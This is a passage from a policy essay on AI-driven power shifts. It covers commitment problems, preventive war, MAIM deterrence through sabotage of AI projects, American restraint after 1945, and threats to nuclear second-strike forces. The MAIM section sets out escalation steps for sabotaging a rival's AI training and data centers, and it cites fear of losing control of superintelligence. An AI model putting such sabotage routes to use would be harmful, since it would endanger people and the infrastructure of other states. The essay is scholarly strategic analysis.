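Next year, however, the leader's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent and stay there. It could then expect 72 a year from war, so it would not accept less than that in peace, and the rival would get at most 28. The rival attacks now because it can expect 40 a year from fighting and no more than 28 from waiting. Both states would have been better off with an equal split, but the leader has no way to bind itself to one.

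It could try paying in advance. It can hand over at most the full 100 in the first year, so the rival would get 100 that year and 28 a year after that. If the rival looks more than six years ahead, war is still the better choice for it.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) derives a condition for war between states that care about the distant future. The rival attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. In the example, Δ is 0.4 and *d* is 0.2. Since 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2, the rival attacks. The condition applies to the shift in a single period, so the same rise spread over eight years, at five percentage points a year, need not lead to war.

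| Situation | Rival's yearly share from war now | Most it can get in peace later | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| War destroys 20%; leader's chance rises from 50% to 60% | 40 | 52 | Wait |
| War destroys 20%; leader's chance rises from 50% to 90% | 40 | 28 | Attack |
| War destroys 60%; leader's chance rises from 50% to 90% | 20 | 64 | Wait |
| War destroys 60% now but nothing later; leader's chance rises from 50% to 100% | 20 | 0 | Attack |

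The third row is closer to a war between nuclear powers. When war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, no shift in the odds is large enough to satisfy Powell's condition. But Powell assumes that war stays equally destructive, and a state with a decisive AI advantage might win without much damage to itself. In the last row, the rival attacks even though war would be terribly destructive, because the leader could later take everything without suffering any damage.

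How much the leader would lose by winning therefore matters as much as whether it could win. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly distinguishes an advantage that makes victory nearly certain from one that also lets the leader win with almost no losses. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) If victory were nearly certain but would still bring heavy losses, the leader might prefer trade to confrontation, and its rivals would have less to fear.

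In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. It need not think badly of the leader. The two governments in his model understand each other's motives perfectly, and the leader asks for more later simply because it can.

Before the First World War, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have gained by promising not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so Fearon thinks it would not have been worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

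Fearon also points out that a rising state may do better by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away. European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason. A state leading in AI could slow down or share its technology, but it would give up part of the lead it was trying to secure.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Patell and Guest adapt this reasoning to the case where a rival does not know what kind of leader it faces. A restrained leader would gain nothing from overriding other states' interests, while an aggressive one would gain a lot. Both kinds want to look restrained until they are safely ahead.

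A leading state can try to look restrained by giving up something it cannot recover. Suppose either kind of leader would lose 10 in a preventive war, and an aggressive one would gain 50 from dominance. A restrained leader would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 60, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of dominance. The aggressive leader can copy any signal a restrained one would be willing to send, so the rival learns nothing from the signal about which kind it faces.

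A penalty for breaking the promise works better, since it reduces the reward for aggression. In this example the penalty would have to be at least 50. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments normally punish a state that breaks a promise in their later dealings with it, but a state that had outgrown the international system might not care. Patell and Guest think it would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered peacefully, but probably not enough to make its promise credible.

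They call the underlying difficulty the power-shift problem. How a government behaves while others can resist it may be weak evidence of what it would do once they could not. Losing a sum of money that would hurt it today might also be trivial after AI had made its economy many times larger.

The type-shift problem is that the leading state may become more aggressive. An election may bring in a new government with more aggressive aims, or the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Even if the rival fully trusts today's officials, it has to allow for some chance that they or their successors will turn aggressive. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival holds off attacking only if that chance is no greater than its losses from war divided by its losses if the leading state trampled it. If it would lose 30 from war and 100 from being trampled, it attacks once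 it puts the chance above 30 percent.

Their proposals include diplomacy, AI systems with written rules that protect other states' sovereignty, stronger congressional control over first strikes and, more speculatively, placing American assets in a third party's custody and building weapons that can fire only in defense.

Their version of restraint is narrower than the promise Fearon's rising state would need to make. It covers only rivals' survival, so the United States could still bargain hard over trade, territory or influence. A rival that cared mainly about survival might accept this, but one that cared about its place in the world might still fear how it would fare in peacetime.

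### Why a rival's doubts help

Reassuring the rival is much easier if it is unsure about the threat. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the Americans would use it to trample anyone. Suppose the rival puts the chances of these at 50 percent, 50 percent and 80 percent, each assuming the one before. The combined chance is 20 percent, below the 30 percent at which it would attack. If the rival were certain of the first two, the United States would have to persuade it to lower the third from 80 percent to 30.

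The rival might also expect the American lead to be temporary, in which case the promise would only have to hold until the rival caught up. But the rival could stop expecting to catch up as AI improved and the American lead grew. A leader that waited until it was clearly winning, as Aschenbrenner suggests in his plan for an offer to China, would make its promise when it was hardest to believe.

Washington also has limited control over what its rivals believe. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The Chinese writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival might therefore see a threat in a commercial AI project that the government neither ran nor planned to use.

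Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that secrecy makes this worse. Satellites can show how large a data center is, but not what its AI can do. He thinks better information would probably reduce the risk of war, but it could also alarm a rival that had underestimated how far behind it was.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* on threats, rather than on promises as Patell and Guest do. They expect great powers to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state a monopoly on superintelligence, out of fear that the state would dominate them or lose control of the AI. Governments that foresee sabotage should therefore be reluctant to attempt a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured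 destruction of the nuclear age.

A state trying to sabotage a rival's AI program would probably begin with espionage. It could then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a model's training. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then fire missiles at data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists by default, because sabotage is much easier than protection. Above-ground data centers cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it.

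They do not expect the standoff to stay stable on its own. They want states to build large data centers far from cities, make clear in advance how they would escalate, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, as in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

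MAIM would avoid the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power that creates it. The rival would keep the ability to stop the leader, so it would not have to trust a promise about the future. The leader would need its rivals' consent to advance for as long as the standoff lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to push states toward inspections and agreed limits rather than last for decades. They hope AI could then advance without any one state pulling far ahead.

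Its main weakness is that no clear line separates acceptable from unacceptable progress. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but as Delaney notes, a state can enlarge its data centers and training runs in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. He also gives the counterargument that uncertainty can deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, so it is more careful.

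Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), would also combine reassurance with protecting AI facilities and threatening to retaliate. The threat would be weakest against covert sabotage, since the victim might not know whom to punish.

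### How likely is a preventive war?

Delaney divides the MAIM argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 percent.

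By the same numbers, the chance that China would attack and the United States would refuse to back down is about 17 percent. These are one researcher's rough judgments, and he acknowledges that the claims affect one another. China would be less likely to attack, for instance, if it expected fierce retaliation. It might also prefer to steal American models and catch up.

Advocates of a US race for superintelligence usually assume that it would give the winner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if a rival believed both things, it would have good reason to attack before the race ended, because a limited strike on data centers could look less dangerous than permanent subjection.

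They see three ways the leader might avoid this. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing for it and the leader would have less reason to hurry. It might hide its progress, but a project that needed so much electricity, equipment and staff would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but they would think so only if the race was so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

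They conclude that both sides would be better off if neither raced, and that each would hold back if it could verify that the other was holding back. Their argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but they do not show that real governments accept them.

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive war is. They place *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, a 2025 article by Zachary Burdette of RAND and three colleagues, at the low end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a separate paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that would make such an attack more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI infers from their work that the likelihood depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI, so officials who teach policymakers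 what AI might do could also be making war more likely.

Experts disagree about what those leaders would believe. Delaney thinks a state that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. One reader of his essay on war, who had looked into the question, put the chance below 10 percent and expected governments to be just as skeptical. Another reader thought rivals would see AI as a harmless commercial product whose military uses grew too gradually to provoke an attack.

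A fast transition could be safer or more dangerous than a slow one. Powell's condition suggests that a slow shift is safer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues instead that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes states careless, and warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

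Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe, so a rival might start a war to prevent an advantage the leader could never have gained. A leader might therefore need its rivals' restraint even if a decisive advantage were impossible.

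## What the United States needed from allies and rivals after 1945

In February 1948 George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, estimated that the United States had about half of the world's wealth and 6.3 percent of its people. No other country tested an atomic bomb until August 1949. Yet the United States gave away billions of dollars, promised to help defend eleven other countries, and left airfields it wanted to keep when small states told it to go. If it held back because ruling without other states' cooperation was too difficult, those states must have been able to withhold things it badly wanted, and we would expect it to have conceded more where it wanted more.

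### Soldiers, airfields, factories and markets

The United States soon ran short of soldiers. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1945-1947* (Schnabel, 1996) puts American forces at more than 12 million in mid-1945 and about 1.56 million two years later. Families and members of Congress wanted the troops home at once, and when the Army slowed its discharges in January 1946, several thousand soldiers demonstrated in Manila. General Eisenhower told Congress that at the earlier pace the country would have "run out of Army" by April, leaving only volunteers, and too few of them.

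The country could have afforded a much larger force. *NSC 68*, a policy paper that State and Defense Department officials wrote for President Truman in 1950, puts military spending at 6 percent of national output in 1949. It estimates that in an emergency the United States could devote more than half its output to defense, foreign aid and investment, as it had during the war. Soldiers were short because voters would not keep a wartime army in peacetime. Machines could relieve such a shortage even in a country with plenty of people and money.

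In March 1946, Schnabel recounts, American war planners concluded that the Soviets could overrun Europe west of the Rhine, attacking with at least three times as many units as the Americans, British and French had together. Matching the Soviet army on the ground would have cost too much, so the planners relied on bombers, which needed airfields around Britain, Egypt and India. They considered preventing Britain's defeat vital to American security.

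On August 9, 1945, the day the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki, Truman opened a radio address with plans to secure overseas bases, according to *Overseas Bases and the Expansion of US Military Presence* (2021). That October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked the State Department to negotiate for military rights in 9 "essential" and 25 "required" areas. Many of the host countries wanted foreign troops to leave. By June 1946 the Joint Chiefs had cut the list to 30 areas, only six of them "essential", and had stopped asking for exclusive rights. Iceland, Greenland and the Azores were at the top of the list.

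Foreign industry mattered to the United States because a rival might gain control of it. Washington could do without the output of the Ruhr or Osaka, since American factories already made about half of the world's manufactured goods. The historian Melvyn Leffler argues in *The American Conception of National Security* (2019) that officials felt threatened because the Second World War had taught them to fear any hostile power that gathered the resources of Europe and Asia, not because they expected Stalin to start a war. Kennan counted five regions that could produce modern military power: the United States, Britain, the Rhineland, Japan and the Soviet Union. He wanted to keep the Soviet Union from gaining control of any of the others.

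Uranium was closer to a true chokepoint, since most of the ore for American bombs came from one mine in the Belgian Congo. Under a wartime agreement, Britain shared the ore and could veto American use of the bomb. In January 1948, while waiting for American aid, Britain gave up the veto and let the United States take all of the Congo's production for two years in return for some technical information. Britain ended up with less control over American power even though the United States needed its share of the ore.

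American farmers and manufacturers also wanted foreign customers. Europeans needed far more American goods than they could pay for, because they exported too little to earn the dollars. The historian Curt Cardwell sees this "dollar gap" as central to American policy, and argues that officials fought the Cold War more to preserve an open world economy than to contain the Soviet Union. Leffler puts more weight on security. The two motives are hard to tell apart in practice, because Europeans who could not buy American goods might also turn to Communist parties.

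### The British loan and the Marshall Plan

The way American treatment of Britain changed within three years supports the cost explanation. Truman ended Lend-Lease, which had supplied Britain during the war without requiring cash, a week after Japan accepted defeat. Britain, close to bankruptcy, asked for help and in December 1945 got a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 percent interest, repayable over fifty years. In return, it had to reduce its discrimination against American exports and, within a year of the loan taking effect, let holders of pounds earned in trade exchange them for dollars. Britain began allowing this in July 1947, but so many holders wanted dollars that it had to stop after five weeks.

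The Marshall Plan, which began in 1948, was far more generous. The United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion over four years, mostly as grants, and Britain received the largest share, more than $3 billion. Washington also let the Europeans keep discriminating against American goods while they recovered. It offered these terms because American officials had become much more worried since 1945 about what they would lose if Western Europe collapsed or went Communist, not because Britain had become more deserving.

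The payments were affordable. Spread over four years, $13 billion comes to $3.25 billion a year, or about 1.3 percent of American output in 1949. *NSC 68* puts all foreign assistance that year at 2 percent of output, a third of military spending.

Washington gave aid generously, but it also used the threat of withdrawing that aid to pressure recipients. Secretary of State George Marshall warned Italians before their 1948 election that aid would stop if they voted the Communists into power, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly funded the campaigns of the Communists' opponents. A rich AI power that handed out goods freely might likewise gain influence over the recipients without accepting any limit on itself.

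America's allies also needed less persuading than one might expect. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called American dominance in Western Europe an "empire by invitation", because European governments asked for more American involvement than Washington at first wanted to give. British and French ministers pressed for aid and then for a military guarantee. If Lundestad is right, the United States won consent easily because the Europeans wanted much of what it was giving.

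Weaker states invited the United States in largely because the Soviet army was in Germany and they wanted protection from it. The case is therefore a poor guide to a world with one overwhelming power, because a leader that had defeated or outgrown every rival would be the only state the others could need protection from.

### Greenland and the North Atlantic Treaty

The United States' need for Greenland led it to offer Denmark a concession. American troops had used the island since 1941 under an agreement with the Danish envoy in Washington, and after the war Denmark wanted the island back. In December 1946 the United States offered to buy Greenland for $100 million, and Denmark refused. Iceland had already turned down an American request for long leases and agreed only to let American civilians run an airfield. Both hosts saw a threat to their sovereignty and little they wanted in return.

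Meanwhile France was holding up a larger American project, a West German state whose coal and steel would help Europe recover, because the French feared a strong Germany. France accepted the state in June 1948, after the Americans and British had promised no general withdrawal of their troops from Germany until peace in Europe was secure. Talks on a wider security treaty began the next month.

The treaty that created NATO followed in April 1949. It treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but requires each to take only "such action as it deems necessary", wording that preserved Congress's power to decide on war. No member could leave for twenty years. Denmark, Iceland and Portugal were among the twelve founders, although Portugal was a dictatorship. By the end of 1951 all three had signed new agreements letting American forces use Greenland, Iceland and the Azores. Denmark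 kept its sovereignty over Greenland, and the United States got its bases there as an ally helping to carry out a common defense.

A 1949 State Department paper on military aid describes a division of labor in which the United States and Canada would develop strategic air defenses while countries closer to the likely fighting built up land forces. According to the paper, this would give all of them "greater security at less cost" than any could achieve alone. In October 1949 Congress approved about $1.3 billion in military aid, mostly for treaty members, but it withheld most of their share until they agreed on a joint defense plan.

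After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the United States wanted West German soldiers as well, and in September it offered its allies more American divisions and an American supreme commander if they would agree. Although it was the stronger side, the United States acted first, sending the commander and four more divisions in 1951, and then waited four years for what it had asked for in return. France held up German rearmament until 1954, and West Germany joined NATO only in 1955, after giving up the right to make atomic, biological and chemical weapons on its territory.

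The United States gave its allies money, but its promise to defend them was the larger contribution. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, promising to fight for Denmark or France meant that American cities could eventually be attacked in a war over another country's border. No ally could have forced the United States to accept that risk, and it is hard to see why it would have done so if it could have defended Western Europe without the Europeans.

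### What Moscow could give

In 1944 American commanders expected to invade Japan and wanted the Soviet Union to attack Japanese forces in Manchuria. Schnabel describes how the Joint Chiefs, anxious not to put Stalin off, asked the State Department that August to delay discussing the future of captured territories until after Japan's defeat. Officials left the subject off the agenda for talks on the United Nations, and other delegations asked why.

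At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin promised to enter the war against Japan within three months of Germany's surrender. In return, Roosevelt agreed that the Soviet Union would get southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands, a naval base at Port Arthur and a share in running Manchuria's railways. He did not ask the Chinese government, although the port and railways were China's. Secretary of War Henry Stimson later pointed out that Soviet forces could have taken most of what Roosevelt conceded anyway, so the concession was smaller than it looks. By mid-August, Japan was surrendering and the United States no longer needed Soviet help. Stalin asked to occupy the northern half of Hokkaido as well, and Truman refused on August 18.

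The United States needed Soviet cooperation for longer in the joint occupation of Germany. American troops had ended the war deep inside the zone the Allies had assigned to the Soviet Union. Winston Churchill wanted them to stay as leverage. Truman pulled them back in July 1945, and American, British and French garrisons took up their sectors of Berlin. Truman kept to the agreement on zones partly because he still hoped to run Germany with the Soviets, and partly because the Soviet army controlled every road to Berlin.

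The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to join the United Nations, and accepted separate seats for Soviet Ukraine and Byelorussia to secure its membership. The Security Council veto was less of a concession, since the US Senate would have been very unlikely to ratify the Charter unless the United States had a veto too.

American officials also learned how to accept an international rule without giving up much. The Joint Chiefs wanted the United States to annex the Pacific islands that Japan had governed under a League of Nations mandate. Howard Petersen, an assistant secretary of war, argued for putting them under United Nations trusteeship instead. The United States had often said that it wanted no territory. It could also insist on the terms it needed, because it already held the islands and had a Security Council veto. In 1947 it became sole trustee, with the right to build bases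 and close areas to inspection. Trusteeship reassured other governments to some extent and left American forces almost as free as annexation would have.

### The atomic monopoly

For four years only the United States had the atomic bomb, and no defense could reliably stop it. Truman expected the bomb to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. But he had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's series starts with two weapons in 1945, and a count by Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, is higher throughout. The official early figures were released in 1993, according to FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

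| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Both series are small compared with what the Air Force thought it needed. In September 1945 its planners had asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. In early 1947 the United States had none assembled and ready to drop. By the official count, it passed 123 bombs in 1949, the year its monopoly ended, and 466 in 1952.

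The United States first offered to give up its atomic monopoly. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace proposals for international control back to the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944. The plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946 would have created an international authority to own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mines onward. Inspectors would have had access to all countries, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock.

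The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out enforcement. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb program while the Americans still had bombs, trusting them to disarm later, whereas under Gromyko's the Americans would have disarmed before they could check whether other states were complying. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and the leading state's willingness to give up its advantage was not enough to solve it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan that December, and the Soviet Union blocked it in the Security Council.

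The United States also got little from Moscow by using its atomic monopoly as pressure. At a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the American bomb and refused to yield over Romania and Bulgaria. Soviet troops stayed in Eastern Europe. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. This was the type that had bombed Hiroshima, though these planes could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949, by which time the United States and Britain had shown that they could supply the city by air.

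The bomb may have deterred Soviet actions that left no record because they never happened. Stalin left Western Europe alone, did not shoot down planes in the Berlin airlift, and withdrew from Iran in 1946 under American and UN pressure. *NSC 68* credits American atomic superiority, together with the West's other potential strength, with inhibiting Soviet aggression. But it also says the United States was "not prepared to threaten" the use of that superiority to coerce Moscow into an agreement. In 1948, after a briefing on new bomb tests, Truman said he wished Stalin could see a bomb explode, according to the diary of David Lilienthal, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, quoted in CrimeReads. Truman thought there would then be no question of another war, so he seems to have been thinking of deterrence more than of making demands.

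### Why Washington did not attack first

Some officials wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that the idea fitted how air planners thought. They believed that no defense against bombers was complete, so the safest course was to destroy an enemy's bombers before they took off. A board that evaluated the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini urged the government to redefine aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy inflicted serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent Truman the board's report and bracketed those paragraphs for his attention. They did not try to discredit the idea, but said the decision was political and belonged to him.

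Others argued publicly for preventive war after the Soviet test. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told an interviewer that he favored attacking the Soviet Union, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him. Truman later wrote that war does not "prevent" anything except peace.

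Military weakness was one reason to reject a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, concluded that an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might strengthen it. *NSC 68* says it is doubtful that even a completely successful attack would make Moscow ask for terms or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. At the start of a long war, the United States would have lost the allies it wanted to protect.

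The paper also raises moral objections. A surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and the sense of responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a satisfactory order afterward. This last objection is partly practical, because other people's moral judgment of the United States would affect whether they cooperated with it. That is a drawback of coercion even for a government with no scruples.

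Nobody can tell from these years alone whether the moral objection to preventive war would have been enough, because the United States never had sufficient means. The next few years are a somewhat better test, because by 1954 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union still had few ways of reaching American cities. President Eisenhower, who had privately wondered a year earlier whether duty to future generations might require starting a war, rejected preventive war again. He asked a group of officers what they would do, after a victory, with a ruined and ungoverned territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

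Eisenhower had far better means of attacking the Soviet Union than Truman did, but Soviet forces could still have devastated Western Europe, and he had no easy way to govern the Soviet Union after defeating it. American leaders in both periods therefore had practical as well as moral reasons to hold back. This makes the record less reassuring for states facing a country with a decisive lead in AI, whose government could, for the first time, have only moral reasons for restraint.

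### Okinawa, Panama and Guatemala

If the United States restrained itself because it needed other states' cooperation, it should have been harsher toward states whose cooperation it needed less. The usual comparison is between Western Europe and Central America. Dobson and Marsh observe that after 1950 the United States could not topple "inconvenient" leaders in Western Europe or turn its countries into client states. When President Charles de Gaulle told American forces to leave France in 1966, they were gone in about a year.

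Latin America supplied raw materials and had 20 of the 51 founding votes in the United Nations, but it had no large army or industrial region that the Soviet Union might capture. It received much less American aid than Western Europe did. Marshall told Latin American governments in 1948 not to expect a Marshall Plan. The historian Stephen Rabe found that from 1945 to 1952 the twenty republics together received less American economic aid than Belgium and Luxembourg.

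In 1954 the CIA overthrew Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. His land reform had taken property from the American-owned United Fruit Company, and his Communist allies alarmed Washington. Six years earlier the United States had signed the charter of the Organization of American States, which forbids intervention in another member's affairs. The CIA's operation had a budget of about $3 million, roughly a thousandth of a year's Marshall aid, and armed a few hundred exiles, who fought badly. Árbenz fell because his own officers expected the Marines to invade next and would not fight for him.

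But Washington needed less from Guatemala and could also coerce it very easily, so this case cannot show which of the two mattered. Lake's theory of governance costs would predict the same outcome. Cases from other countries better distinguish the two explanations.

The Joint Chiefs badly wanted Okinawa. They told Truman that it was the only base outside Japan's main islands from which American power could reach Manchuria and North China. American troops had captured the island in 1945, and it had no government that could refuse them bases. The United States ruled Okinawa until 1972 and took farmland by force in the 1950s. Its need for bases led it to sign a treaty with Denmark and to impose military rule on Okinawa, where coercion was easier.

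The cost explanation fits Panama and Ecuador less well. Panama's airfields and Ecuador's Galápagos Islands were two of the six areas on the Joint Chiefs' "essential" list of 1946, and the United States could easily have overpowered either country. Ecuador would not agree to a long lease, and the Americans handed back their base there in 1946. In December 1947, after street protests, Panama's legislature unanimously rejected an agreement on the airfields and other wartime sites, and American troops left those too.

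The Joint Chiefs may have exaggerated how essential the sites were, since the United States kept the Canal Zone. Seizing them would also have alarmed the rest of Latin America just as the United States was seeking its votes and a regional defense treaty. Still, the United States wanted the sites, already had soldiers there, and withdrew when a weak neighbor told it to. It also went to some trouble to hide its role in Guatemala, which suggests that open coercion still had serious drawbacks even when the target could not resist.

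### Which of these needs AI could replace

| Need after 1945 | Who could meet it | What Washington gave | Could AI replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | Western Europe | A defense guarantee, aid and American divisions | Largely |
| Air bases | Denmark, Iceland, Portugal, Britain | A defense guarantee | Partly |
| Industry kept out of Soviet hands | Western Europe, Japan | Aid, protection and trade | Only if no rival remained |
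| Uranium | Belgium and Britain | Payment and technical information | Partly |
| Export markets | Western Europe | Grants, and tolerance of trade barriers | Possibly |
| Help in defeating Japan | Soviet Union | Territory and port rights | Largely |
| Cooperation in Germany and Berlin | Soviet Union | Withdrawal to agreed zones | Only by overpowering it |
| Approval of American policy | Most governments | Seats, votes and trusteeship | No |

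Soldiers are the clearest example of something the United States needed from allies that AI could have supplied. Truman's government was short of them because Americans wanted their sons back, and troops in Manila demonstrated to be sent home. Automated forces would not have faced that pressure. With enough automated divisions in Germany, Washington would have had much less reason to wait four years for France to agree to German divisions. It might also have been more willing to occupy places that it did not think were worth sending conscripts to.

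Technology had already started to reduce the need for foreign bases before AI. Bombers that could refuel in the air, and later intercontinental missiles, let the United States attack the Soviet Union from American soil. It kept many of its foreign bases anyway to fight smaller wars, host radar and reassure allies. AI might design aircraft and ships that need fewer stops, but a state would keep some bargaining power if the location of its territory was itself useful, as Greenland's is.

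Uranium followed a similar course. Dependence on the Congo gave Belgium and Britain some leverage over the United States for about a decade. But the Atomic Energy Commission guaranteed prices to American miners, prospectors found large deposits in the West, and by the late 1950s the United States was a leading producer. AI could shorten such a search or find a substitute, though a state would still need an accessible deposit somewhere.

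US officials wanted export markets partly because exports provided jobs, and they feared a return of the Depression. A country whose machines did most of the work would not need foreign customers to keep people employed. Its companies might still want foreign customers, and a government that listened to those companies could keep making concessions to open markets abroad.

The largest need was to keep European and Japanese industry away from Moscow, and automation matters least for this one. The United States could have doubled its own output and still have feared a Soviet Union that controlled the Ruhr. The need came from having a serious rival. It would end if AI made the industry worthless to the rival, or if the rival could no longer threaten the leader whatever it captured. Most of what Washington gave its allies after 1947, including the Marshall Plan and the promise to defend them,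 served this need. A leader's generosity to its allies may therefore depend less on how much its machines can make than on whether its main opponent is still dangerous.

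## Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a state that is behind in AI

According to Premise 3, automated forces could protect the leader from any attack. The hardest test of this premise is a rival's second-strike capability, its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and respond with a devastating nuclear strike. Horowitz (2026) expects AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers to depend mainly on these capabilities. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed with 80,000 Hours whether AI could undermine them. Lalwani described three ways to defeat a rival's second strike: destroying its entire arsenal in a "splendid first strike", disabling the networks that carry its launch orders, or shooting down whatever it launched.

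### What a nearly perfect strike would leave

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 31. Some of those might be unable to reach American cities, since China assigns some warheads to regional forces (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). But most warheads on its newer long-range missiles probably have yields of several hundred kilotons, many times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

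Experts disagree about how much it would help an attacker to face 31 warheads instead of 620. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think even a few surviving weapons would make victory meaningless. US policy has long favored "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. That reasoning makes most sense for a government that already expects a nuclear war, whereas a government thinking of starting one to gain dominance would have to want dominance more than the cities it might lose.

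### Submarines, mobile launchers and silos

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a state with a large AI lead might do this. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines. In clear weather, laser satellites could detect even stationary ones up to 200 meters down. Neither type of satellite could follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would track it once a satellite had found it. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of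 a radar constellation in 2028.

Winter-Levy doubts that underwater drones and sensors could track submarines well enough. Most underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where a rival could destroy them, because Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home. A rival could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

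Submarines have been easier to find in the past. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says this tracking never made possible a first strike that would have prevented Soviet nuclear retaliation, but it shows that a major power can take years to fix a serious weakness.

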